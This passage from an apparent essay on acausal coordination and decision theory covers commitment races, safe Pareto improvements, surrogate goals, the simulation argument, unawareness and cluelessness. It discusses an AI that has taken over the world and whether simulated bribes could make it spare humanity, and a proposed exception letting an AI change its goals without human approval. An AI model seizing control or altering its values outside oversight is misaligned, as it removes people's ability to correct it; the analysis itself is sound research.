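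In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) doubts that such a policy would prevent conflict. It works if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side adjusts its demands in response. But agents who share a decision theory can still differ in how they model a problem or what evidence they notice, so they may not all settle on the same policy. And an agent who refuses to let others' commitments influence her can't be very confident that they will let hers influence them.

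DiGiovanni argues that updatelessness doesn't solve the problem either. It may help an agent whose commitment was simply foolish, for example because she hadn't thought of another fair way to divide things. But if two updateless agents both avoid using what they learn about each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's choices. Each has a reason to dare if its earlier beliefs imply that the other is likely to swerve. Soto goes further and argues that updatelessness leaves most such problems unsolved.

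DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. That seems right, and the Chicken example supports it, since binding oneself is worthwhile only when the other driver is quite unlikely to have done the same. However, two overconfident agents could still both bind themselves and crash.

### Acausal normalcy

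Andrew Critch argues that no powerful information hazards about acausal trade stand up to careful reasoning. An information hazard is an idea that can harm people who learn or spread it. Some people have found the subject distressing, and Critch thinks this is because they focus on the worst imaginable trades with a single partner.

He makes three changes to the usual picture, in which two civilisations simulate each other and strike a bargain:

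1. Simulating someone who is simulating you leads to an endless series of nested simulations. It is much cheaper for each side to write out an argument about the other, and such arguments can support each other without an infinite regress.
2. It is inefficient to bargain with one partner at a time. A civilisation would do better to work out what many others value and produce that, so that all of them have a reason to reward it.
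3. Civilisations can also influence which norms the others accept, for example by refusing to take part in certain kinds of trade.

Critch thinks one likely norm is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a country's border. Very different minds can easily notice these boundaries, and most agents have some they want others to respect. Someone who reasons carefully about distant agents should then arrive at something close to ordinary morality, including honesty and nonviolence. Critch also expects the norms to allow civilisations time to discover them, since nearly everyone would want that.

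Wei Dai questioned whether civilisations would settle on norms like these when they could merge their goals into one. He also pointed out that most of the agents involved might be misaligned AI systems. Critch replied that merging requires norms too, because agents need some way to decide whether to merge with an agent that has exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share.

Critch's argument is a good reason not to assume that distant agents are mostly extortionists, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore threats altogether, because a norm can be popular without everyone following it. Critch notes that people often treat one another badly, and doubts that AI systems would automatically obey acausal norms. In the running example, if such norms prevented 90% of the threats, the remaining threats would reduce the sum by 30, to +219. If they prevented only 10%, the sum would be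 −21.

### Could advanced agents solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI systems (ASI) needn't rush to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it models the other agent in enough detail to discover that agent's commitments. Both sides can then choose moderate demands and limit the damage if those demands are incompatible.

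In the post's example, two agents divide a pie. Each commits to taking 51% and to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%. Each also destroys another 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% its own share falls below 51%. They end up with 47% each, so a small disagreement wastes only 6% of the pie.

Larger disagreements are much more destructive. If both agents follow the same rule but each demands 60%, each gets 20%. If each demands two-thirds, neither gets anything. The proposal therefore depends on advanced agents making similar guesses about what is fair.

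The post's author later found another problem. Suppose an agent refuses unfair demands, except from anyone who became completely inflexible before learning about this exception. The agent avoids some fights, and the exception doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become inflexible, because it excludes those it influenced. But if enough agents reason this way, becoming inflexible early is advantageous after all, and the race may start again.

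A commenter argued that refusing could still deter such agents. An agent that has made itself as unresponsive as a rock no longer reacts to incentives, but its earlier self could, and a policy of refusing makes the decision to become unresponsive less attractive. The author thought this might better explain how commitment races could end fairly. Deterrence works only if the earlier agent could anticipate the refusal, perhaps by imagining some of the simpler reasoning behind it. By the end of the discussion, the author was much less confident than the title suggests.

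### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them do at least as well as they would have without the change, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

Alice and Bob could agree to swerve and get 3 each. But neither will want this deal if each expects to get 5 by daring while the other swerves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example adds an action for Bob, "concede", which gives Alice 8 and Bob 0. Bob would never normally choose it, because swerving is always better for him.

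Before they drive, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, reveal them together, and then act as follows:

| What they write | What they then do | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
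| Both dare | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This makes no outcome worse for either driver and preserves the incentives. In the earlier calculation, binding oneself to dare was better than waiting if p was below 1/6. With the new payoffs, binding is worth 5 − 7p and waiting 4 − p, so the threshold is still 1/6. If Alice and Bob play the new game as they would have played the old one, both should prefer the new game, even if they disagree about who would have swerved.

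That "if" matters because drivers who know that a crash is less likely might become more willing to dare. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, discusses this problem in its April 2026 research agenda. One solution is for each agent to demand exactly what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part. But the other agent must be able to verify this, which requires knowing what the first would have done in a situation that never arose.

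The agenda also describes surrogate goals. An agent gives its successor an extra goal that the agent itself doesn't care about, such as preventing the creation of some harmless object. The successor gives in to threats against this goal as readily as to threats against its original goals. A threatener will therefore target the surrogate goal if that is slightly easier. If it then carries out the threat, it harms nothing the original agent cared about. If surrogate goals halved the average loss per threat in the running example from 6 to 3, the sum would rise from −51 to +99. But if they also made threats twice as common, the sum would fall back to −51.

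*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies agents who choose programs that can respond to one another. Two programs that would otherwise end up in conflict can "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to take part in renegotiation, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether this result holds under weaker assumptions, including when one agent commits first.

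The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. It plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out these improvements, and to encourage AI companies to keep the option open. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

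### What people can use now

Most of these solutions, when used between distant agents, require abilities that people don't have. A person can't inspect the reasoning of an agent in another galaxy or show that agent what she would have done in different circumstances. She also can't reliably bind her future self, let alone a successor. Surrogate goals, renegotiation and carefully timed commitments are therefore mainly useful to highly capable agents.

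The same limitations protect her to some extent. If she can't work out what any particular distant agent has resolved to do, its threat can't influence her, and an agent that understands this has little reason to threaten her. She can preserve this protection by not modelling possible extortionists in detail. She loses little by doing so in the running example, where cooperation doesn't require such detailed knowledge. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that may be simulating her, because it could affect her directly.

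She can also avoid making sweeping commitments before she understands them. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He later wrote that he was glad he hadn't been able to bind himself.

People can already use some safe Pareto improvements in disputes on Earth. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, imagine two countries competing for a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each writes down whether it would send its navy or only announce a claim, and both then act according to an agreed table, much as Alice and Bob do. Outsiders can check afterwards whether the countries kept their promises, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce the agreement without either side having to know what the other is thinking.

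## Agents who may be simulating us

Refusing to model distant extortionists does not protect the altruist from an agent that is simulating her. She might be the simulation, in which case the simulator controls everything around her. Or she might be a physical person with a simulated copy elsewhere, and the simulator might help or harm things she cares about depending on what the copy does. The two cases affect the expected value of her choices differently.

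### The simulation argument

The best-known reason to take simulators seriously is Bostrom's argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. He assumes that the simulated people would be conscious. As an illustration, if 1% of civilisations like ours become able to build such computers, 1% of those want to simulate their past, and each of these runs a million simulations, there are 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for every original one. About 99% of people with experiences like ours are then simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none of those that do want to run such simulations, or almost everyone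 with experiences like ours is simulated. If the last claim is true and we have no evidence about which of these people we are, he thinks we should be nearly certain that we are simulated. He doesn't claim that it is true, and Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites him as giving the simulation hypothesis a probability of about 20%.

### If the altruist is a simulation

Most simulations of people like us would probably be short, since a simulator can run many short ones with the computing power needed for one long one. In a short simulation, trying to shape the next billion years achieves nothing, but trying to help people and animals now may still work. Brian Tomasik estimates how much this matters in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). "Future fanaticism" is his term for the view that our effects on the far future make near-term welfare negligible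 by comparison.

His calculation can be simplified as follows:

1. Suppose a civilisation's far future contains X times as much conscious experience as Earth will contain in the next century or two. Tomasik thinks X may be 10^30 or more.
2. A fraction F of that experience belongs to detailed, short simulations of planets that are about to colonise space, as Earth may be. There are then F·X simulated Earths for each original.
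3. Near-term help is worth 1 on every Earth, original or simulated. If the altruist and all her copies choose it, they achieve 1 + F·X.
4. Far-future work matters only on the original Earth, where it is worth T·D·X. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience. D is a discount for how hard the far future is to influence.

The value of far-future work relative to near-term help is therefore

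T·D·X / (1 + F·X)

Tomasik sets T at 10^4 because a few future minds might have extraordinarily intense experiences. He sets D at 10^−3, partly because it is hard to know whether a far-future project will do good or harm and partly because later generations may undo it. If X is 10^30, the result depends on F as follows.

| Fraction of far-future experience in such simulations (F) | Simulated Earths per original | Far-future work relative to near-term help |
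|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10^31 |
| 10^−15 | 10^15 | 10^16 |
| 10^−6 (Tomasik's estimate) | 10^24 | 10^7 |
| Nearly 1 | 10^30 | 10 |

Tomasik estimates that far-future work is still ten million times as valuable as short-term work, but accounting for simulations reduces its lead by a factor of 10^24. A bigger future can't restore that lead because it would also contain more simulated Earths, so the ratio stays below T·D/F however large X is.

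Since F is a fraction, near-term help can't be the better option with Tomasik's values of T and D, but it could be with other values. If future experiences are no more intense or controllable than ours, T is 1 and near-term help is better whenever F is above 0.1%. Tomasik thinks F could be anywhere from nearly 100% to below 10^−15, so the calculation is better evidence against enormous ratios than for any particular ratio.

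The formula already includes the far greater influence she would have on the original Earth, so that influence is not a further reason to act as if she were there. It compares the 10^31 units of influence she has if she is the original with the good that 10^24 simulated copies can do. She also needn't be confident that simulations exist. If there is a 1% chance that F is 10^−6 and F is otherwise zero, near-term help is still worth about 10^22 in expectation, and the ratio is 10^9.

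A follower of CDT gets the same ratio without giving her copies any weight. She has a 1 in (1 + F·X) chance of being on the original Earth, so she divides the value of far-future work by 1 + F·X. The possibility of being simulated is therefore relevant even to people who reject everything else about acausal coordination.

The calculation assumes that simulators include most of Earth's people and animals in some detail. If they simulate only a single party, the distant strangers the altruist tries to help may not exist.

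In the running example, the sign of the sum depends on whether she gives up near-term or far-future goods. Suppose she sacrifices near-term help in the hope that distant strangers will shape their own far futures more to her liking. If nine-tenths of those strangers are in short simulations, b falls from 3 to 0.3 and the sum is 30 − 51 = −21. If the sacrifices are instead in the far future and the benefits in the near term, c falls to 0.1 and the sum rises to 300 − 5.1 = +294.9. If both are in the far future, b and c each fall by nine-tenths and the sum stays positive, at +24.9.

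### If a simulator responds to her choice

A simulator might also reward or punish what it observes. Suppose cooperating makes it more likely by p that a simulator will reward the altruist's values, and more likely by q that one will punish them. If the reward and the punishment are both of size s, this adds

(p − q) × s

to the value of cooperating. As in Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, under CDT she counts this only to the extent that she thinks she may be the simulation, while under EDT or FDT she can count it even if she is certain that she is the original.

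A simulator with a large universe could make s enormous. If s is a million, then p = 0.0010 and q = 0.0009 add 100 to the running example, for a total of +349. If p and q are swapped, the total is +149. Punishment would cancel the original +249 if it were more likely than reward by only about 0.00025, or by 0.00000025 if s were a billion, and nobody can estimate the motives of unknown simulators that precisely.

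Pascal's wager faces the same problem. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. The many-gods objection is that other possible gods might punish that belief, or reward only doubters. For every simulator who rewards cooperation with distant strangers, we can imagine another who punishes it. The two need not be equally likely, however. Simulators would be physical agents with reasons for running simulations and limited resources, so there could be some evidence about what they would do.

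An argument from Bostrom gives one reason to expect p to be larger than q. If no civilisation can be sure that it isn't simulated, each must consider that its simulators may be judging it, perhaps by moral standards. Even a civilisation that nobody is simulating would then have a reason to behave well, which gives all the simulated ones more reason to do the same. The argument relies on most simulators having moral standards that we would recognise. A simulator studying competition might prefer subjects who compete. Bostrom thinks that the practical implications of living in a simulation are fairly modest, and that ordinary study of the world we see is our best guide to how simulators have set it up.

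There is a better reason to think that some acts make punishment, or something equivalent, more likely. Simulating a civilisation that runs its own simulations could take prohibitive amounts of computing power, so a simulator might shut the simulation down when its inhabitants were about to reach that stage. The philosopher Preston Greene argues that people should consider this risk before creating such simulations, and that it gives them a reason to doubt that creating them has positive expected value. He finds a similar risk in physics experiments designed to test whether we are simulated. This argument requires fewer guesses about the simulator's values, because almost any simulator has to economise on computing power. However, it has little bearing on whether the altruist should cooperate, because giving some of her money to other people's causes makes her no harder to simulate.

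### Could humans buy kind treatment?

The most detailed dispute about rewards from simulators concerns an AI system that has taken over the world and does not care about people. The usual example is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Some people have hoped that such a system, if it followed something like FDT, would leave humans a share of the universe as part of an acausal bargain.

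Nate Soares, co-author of the FDT paper, thinks this hope rests on a misunderstanding, because such an AI cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips, and humans who have lost control of the world have nothing to offer. Matolcsi (2024) suggests in reply, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, that other humans could make the offer. In worlds where people build a safe AI and settle much of the universe, they could simulate many young AIs that have just taken over, and give ten real planets to each one that permanently left Earth to its humans. An AI that has really taken over can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to give up one planet for a chance of ten.

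If the AI cares equally about every planet and would otherwise get nothing from the simulators, sparing Earth is worthwhile when the probability that it is in such a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%. The successful humans can raise this probability by running more simulations. Suppose a fraction h of civilisations like ours keep control of their AI systems, and hostile AI systems take over the rest. The hostile systems each give up one planet, so each successful civilisation must give them more than (1 − h)/h planets in total. If h is 1%, this is only 99 planets. Earth is a tiny part of the reachable universe, so even a small chance of success could be enough to compensate AI systems for sparing it.

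Soares objects that h may be far smaller than 1%. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may not know which outcome is already nearly certain. If success would now require 75 lucky coin flips in a row, h is about 1 in 4 × 10^22, and the successful worlds could hardly spare a single star for the others. Matolcsi answers that the successful civilisations need only resemble ours closely enough to have had the same idea, so we should count those that diverged from us as long as 200 years ago, not just those that diverge from now on. This seems right for a deal based on simulations, though a civilisation that diverged so long ago may have more trouble recreating the AI systems we would build.

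Sparing humans may also require the AI to give up more than one planet. *But why would the AI kill us?*, also by Soares, points out that an AI could kill everyone just by capturing the sun's energy, which would leave the Earth to freeze. Leaving humans alone might therefore slow its expansion, and every year more galaxies move permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe and, allowing for competition from alien civilisations, puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. If h is 1%, a successful civilisation would then have to give up about a millionth of everything it had. That would still be feasible, but if h were below one in a hundred million, even its entire universe wouldn't be enough.

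Soares also doubts that the successful humans would want to give up the planets, since they could use them for good lives of their own. Matolcsi expects that at least some people would give up part of their share, and says that he intends to. But commenters pointed out that a promise made now can't bind anyone in that future. The danger would be over by then, and the people who made the promise might have decided that the planets could do more good elsewhere. This is a serious weakness, because the AI has to predict what the successful humans will do once they have nothing left to gain.

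Another commenter suggested that an AI that had taken over could simulate its own younger self, and that it could run far more simulations than humans could if AI systems usually won. The young AI would then conclude that its simulator was probably not human. This matters if the AI cares only about which situation it is most likely in. If it adds up planets across all its copies, simulations that offer no reward leave the sum unchanged, and the same commenter doubted that the number of simulations should matter. To change the sum, rival simulators would have to reward AI systems for killing humans or punish them for sparing humans, which again makes the answer depend on p − q.

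Matolcsi has some reason to think p is larger in this case. The descendants of a civilisation like ours could plausibly simulate such a takeover, and some of its members have publicly said what they would reward. The altruist has no comparable evidence about her own choices. Matolcsi admits he doesn't know what simulators might want from people like us, and his only guess is ordinary morality.

### Barriers to acausal trade

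The simulated version of the deal has an important advantage over most acausal trade. The successful humans can create the AI, see what it wants and provide it in return. Without simulations, they might not know whether to make paperclips or giant gold obelisks. They could divide their resources among many possible goals, but would still have to estimate how common each one is.

Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series *Acausal trade* describes several obstacles to such trade. Distant agents have only a statistical picture of one another, based on physics, the chances of life evolving and perhaps some simulations. If most agents are unusual, it may be nearly impossible to work out who is there to trade with. Those who exist may have goals that don't combine well or incompatible ideas of fairness, and their makers may have designed them not to trade. Armstrong thinks there could be enough possible agents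 for a lot of trade to happen anyway, but that there might also be no trade at all.

An agent with rare goals has particularly little to gain, because she can't tell distant agents that she exists. Her existence is some evidence that agents like her are more common than she thought, but only agents like her have that evidence. She also has less reason to take part. Armstrong imagines that a community of humans with shared goals puts one person in charge whose decision theory is, by coincidence, unconnected to everyone else's. Distant agents can't know this, so that person can refuse to trade without changing how they treat humanity. The community can't plan for this, because deliberately choosing such a person would not be a coincidence.

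In the running example, suppose nobody else shares the altruist's values and each cooperating stranger produces only 0.005 units of what she values. The sum is then 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.005 − 1 = −0.5, which is much less than +249 but better than the −51 she would get if 100 like-minded agents were correlated with her and no strangers were.

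## How unawareness enters an expected value

If the altruist in the running example had never thought about threats, she would have valued cooperating at +249. When she added them, using numbers invented for illustration, the total fell to −51. The +249 figure left out a term, although its arithmetic was correct. Her new total may still leave out others.

### What the formula needs

The evidential formula sums over every possible world, but nobody can list whole worlds. In practice she lists hypotheses, such as "a stranger cooperates", each of which covers an enormous number of worlds. The formula becomes

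V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × V(a, h), summing over all hypotheses h

Here V(a, h) is the average value of the worlds that h covers, weighted by how likely each is if she does a and h is true. This works only if her list of hypotheses is complete and she understands each one well enough to calculate that average.

Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that +249 is right and a 20% chance that the answer depends on something she hasn't thought of. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 249 + 0.2X = 199.2 + 0.2X, where X is the average value of cooperating in those cases. The total is negative if X is below −996. Leaving those cases out amounts to assuming that X is also 249, and she has no particular reason to believe that.

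Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to destroy an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. It doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants, or that she could use a targeted chemical instead. On their definition, she is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision without more evidence or reflection. A person can therefore be unaware of a possibility because nobody has the concepts for it yet, or because they are absent-minded.

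In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways awareness can grow. In expansion, a person adds a possibility missing from her list, as the altruist did with threats. In refinement, she divides a possibility already on it. The altruist did this when she realised that some of the cooperating strangers might be in short simulations, which reduced b from 3 to 0.3 in one version of the sum.

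Being unaware of something is different from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* illustrates this with someone buying a firm that may face a lawsuit. Under the first contract, the buyer is liable for the lawsuit. Under the second, the seller is liable. Under the third, the seller is liable but the buyer pays him extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first and second contracts. A buyer who is certain that there will be one is indifferent between the second and third. No buyer can be certain of both, so one who is indifferent among all three contracts is unaware of the possible lawsuit.

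### Reverse Bayesianism

When a person learns that something is true, ordinary Bayesian updating requires her to rule out the worlds where it is false and scale up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same. This can't add new possibilities to the ones she already considers. If she was certain that one of two things would happen, ordinary updating will never give a third any probability.

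Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose running Bayesian updating backwards, so that when someone thinks of a new possibility, she scales all the old probabilities down by the same factor. Suppose the altruist believes that a distant agent able to model her will trade with her with probability 0.6 and ignore her with probability 0.4. She then realises that the agent might threaten her, and gives this a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old possibilities, so their probabilities become 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. She still thinks the agent is one and a half times as likely to trade with her as to ignore her.

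Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. The main one is that a discovery shouldn't change a person's preference between two bets that pay the same if the new possibility occurs. Before the altruist thought of threats, she would have been indifferent between winning 2 if the agent trades and winning 3 if it ignores her, since each bet was worth 1.2. If neither bet pays anything when the agent makes a threat, she has no obvious reason to prefer one now. She will stay indifferent only if the ratio of the probabilities of trading and being ignored remains 3 to 2.

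They apply the same rule when someone discovers that an act can have a consequence she had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, not realising that the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and about yellow fever, but not about the connection between them. A causal decision theorist who comes to believe in acausal dependence is in a similar position. She already knew about her choice and about distant agents, but thought one had no bearing on the other.

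The rule preserves ratios but doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply starting probabilities either. That seems fair, but it limits how much the rule can help the altruist. Suppose that trade is worth 10 to her, being ignored 0 and a threat −40. The expected value falls from 6 to 4.8 − 8 = −3.2. Scaling down the old probabilities accounts for only 1.2 of the drop. The other 8 comes from the threat's probability of 0.2 and its value of −40, both of which she had to supply herself.

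### When the ratio should change

Sometimes a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, your partner says that she is working late, and then you see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Somebody then points out that your birthday is coming up and that they may be planning a surprise party, which you hadn't thought of. This makes an affair less likely compared with a warm friendship. If you gave the affair 0.6 and the friendship 0.4 before, you might now reasonably give them 0.2 and 0.8, but reverse Bayesianism requires you to keep the ratio at 3 to 2.

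The ratio can also change when someone only refines her list. Suppose a person wonders whether the foreign-language film at her local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. She realises that the difficulty of the language will affect how much she enjoys it. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and so would probably choose a film with easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before, although she has added no new kind of film.

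The altruist could easily be in this position. Once she has thought of threats, she may realise that prudent agents would avoid dealing with strangers because of them. That would make being ignored more likely relative to trade. She might divide the remaining 0.8 into 0.3 for trade and 0.5 for being ignored, which lowers the expected value further, from −3.2 to −5.

A defender of the rule can say that in these cases the person's awareness first grows, with the ratios unchanged, and she then learns something in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because only the new idea itself prompts the second step. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) also separates two stages, but for a different reason. Roussos argues that we must explain how a person's picture of the possibilities changes before we can say how her probabilities should extend to the new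 picture.

Later papers modify the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. Schipper (2025) considers an agent who is slightly unsure which of several starting probability functions to trust. The agent applies reverse Bayesianism to each function and to her confidence in them, then uses whichever she now trusts most. If her most trusted function has changed, the ratios between her probabilities can change too, even though she has followed the rule throughout.

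Steele and Stefánsson conclude that keeping the ratio is reasonable when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes much of what an altruist might discover about acausal coordination, because a new idea about how distant agents reason will usually affect several of her estimates.

### The catch-all

She could instead plan for surprises by adding a catch-all to her list. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, build a model with a consequence called "none of the above". With two possible acts and two known consequences, there are four ways things could turn out, since each act could lead to either consequence. Adding "none of the above" makes nine, five of which are only partly describable.

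In this model, a person's willingness to bet on a surprise shows how probable she thinks it is. How much she values it is harder to measure, because a bet's prize must be something that someone can hand over. Karni and Vierø therefore add acts that deliver whatever new consequence turns up, if one does. Her choices among these acts show whether she views the unknown with fear or excitement. Someone who fears it might take the familiar route to India round the Cape instead of sailing west, even if the known dangers of the two routes are similar.

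A discovery needn't make the catch-all less probable. When explorers found an unknown region of the Earth, fewer remained to be found. But the discoveries of relativity and the structure of DNA raised new questions and could reasonably have made scientists think they knew less than they had supposed.

This shows that a person can coherently act as if the catch-all has a probability and a value, but the altruist wants to know which numbers she *should* use. Her feelings about the unknown aren't much evidence of how good it is for other people. The method also requires bets that someone can eventually settle, which excludes bets on what distant agents did.

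Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all is well defined. "Everything not on my list" makes sense only relative to the set of all possibilities, which the person can't survey. They concede that she may be able to have a credence in the catch-all, since people have credences in many vague propositions, but they don't accept that rationality requires her to have one.

Past experience is the most promising source for the probability. As Steele and Stefánsson note, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base it on how often the agent has been unaware of things before. An altruist who has had to revise her sum for like-minded agents, then threats, then simulators, can reasonably expect further revisions. The value is much harder to estimate from this record, because threats reduced the sum, while simulators could raise or lower it depending on which goods she was giving up.

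The record may also be a biased sample. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that people who want to act may think more readily of ways acting would help, while people anxious about risk may think more readily of ways it could go wrong. The ideas they have also depend on what they happen to read and whom they talk to. If the altruist discovers one new danger, then to judge whether to expect more, she would have to know how likely she was to think of this one under various assumptions about what else is missing.

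Even rough limits on X may not settle whether cooperating has positive expected value. Suppose she keeps the 20% probability and is confident only that X is between −2,000 and +2,000. Cooperating is then worth somewhere between −200.8 and +599.2.

### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

DiGiovanni proposes a way to calculate with this sort of vagueness. It uses imprecise credences, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. In the running example, it works as follows:

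1. The altruist lists the hypotheses she is aware of and adds the catch-all. One hypothesis is that a given stranger cooperates.
2. She divides each hypothesis into more specific scenarios, which stand in for the worlds it covers. Perhaps a cooperating stranger has understood what she values, or perhaps it has misunderstood.
3. She gives each scenario a value, here 3 if the stranger has understood and 0 if it hasn't. She then considers every probability function that her evidence allows. Suppose that one gives understanding a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1.
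4. She calculates the expected value of each act under each function. The value of b is 2.7 under the first and 0.3 under the second, so cooperating is worth either 270 − 51 = +219 or 30 − 51 = −21.

An act's unawareness-inclusive expected value is the set of its expected values under all the functions being considered. Under DiGiovanni's unanimity rule, one act is better than another if and only if it has a higher expected value under every function. If neither act is better and their expected values differ under at least one function, the acts are incomparable.

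The table shows four options, with values measured relative to doing nothing.

| Option | Probability of understanding is 0.9 | Probability of understanding is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Do a small, certain good instead | +1 | +1 |
| Cooperate | +219 | −21 |
| Cooperate more cheaply (c = 0.9) | +224.1 | −15.9 |

She can compare the two ways of cooperating even though their ranges overlap almost completely, with one running from −21 to +219 and the cheaper one from −15.9 to +224.1. The cheaper way is better by 5.1 under both functions, so it is better overall. To see this, she has to compare the acts under one function at a time. The ranges overlap because she doesn't know how well strangers understand her, but that affects both acts equally.

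Neither way of cooperating is comparable with doing nothing. The less demanding way adds a bonus of 5.1, but cooperating is still worse than doing nothing if understanding is unlikely. A bonus would have to be larger than 21 to make cooperating better under both functions.

Of the two options, only the small, certain good is better than doing nothing. It still isn't better than cooperating, because cooperating is better if understanding is likely. DiGiovanni accepts that an altruist may therefore have no reason to prefer a clearly positive option to one that isn't clearly positive.

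The same method applies outside acausal coordination. DiGiovanni's main example is research on keeping control of AI systems. In one version, this research reduces the chance that AI systems take over and colonise space by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance that benevolent humans do so by 1 point, that malevolent humans do by 0.1 points and that something else happens by 0.9 points. Suppose the AI systems' future is worth 0.7, the benevolent humans' 2.0, the malevolent humans' −0.2 and anything else 0. The research is then worth +0.0058. If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, the research is worth −0.0122. DiGiovanni invented the numbers, but the example shows that a description as coarse as "benevolent humans" can cover futures different enough to change whether the research has positive or negative value.

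If the altruist instead averages the results with equal weights, cooperating is worth +99 and they should do it. DiGiovanni objects that nothing justifies equal weights over any others, so averaging would bring back the precision that the set was supposed to avoid.

However, the boundaries of the set are also hard to justify, and they can matter just as much. If the lowest admissible probability of understanding were 0.2 instead of 0.1, cooperating would be worth at least 60 − 51 = +9, and the rule would favour it. DiGiovanni admits that the precise numbers are arbitrary and defends the model only as the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind. That defence is reasonable when small changes to the boundaries don't change the result, but when they do, a verdict of "incomparable" may be as arbitrary as a precise estimate.

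### Complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves described a closely related problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Helping someone across a road might delay a driver and so change which child he later conceives, with enormous effects on the future. Greaves thinks we can reasonably ignore these effects because they seem just as likely to be good as bad.

A person faces complex cluelessness when they have some reason to think the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be better, some reason to think those of the other act would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The altruist's choice fits this description well, because correlated strangers are a reason to expect cooperating to do good and threats are a reason to expect it to do harm.

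A person can be clueless without being unaware of anything, because she may have a complete list of possibilities and still be unable to decide how likely they are. Unawareness also doesn't always lead to cluelessness. A house buyer who has missed a few possible problems can usually still choose sensibly between two houses, because what she does know matters more.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines Greaves's problem with imprecise credences and a rule much like DiGiovanni's, on which an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every admissible probability function. He argues that, once we count the indirect effects of our donations on the far future, we may be unable to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. DiGiovanni draws a similar conclusion about impartial altruism in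 general, but bases it on unawareness. Even an altruist who had precise probabilities for every hypothesis on her list, and for the catch-all, could face DiGiovanni's problem. She would know how likely a stranger was to cooperate, but not how likely the stranger was to cooperate and to have understood what she wanted.

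## Keeping to a policy when new possibilities come to mind

When the altruist thinks of threats, she can recalculate her sum and act on the new total. This is harder for an updateless agent, because she follows the policy that was best by her earlier beliefs, and those beliefs may have left out the situation she now faces.

### The counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a predictor called Omega, who is always honest and knows what people would do in situations they never face. Omega tells an agent that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, then asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet him again.

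Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

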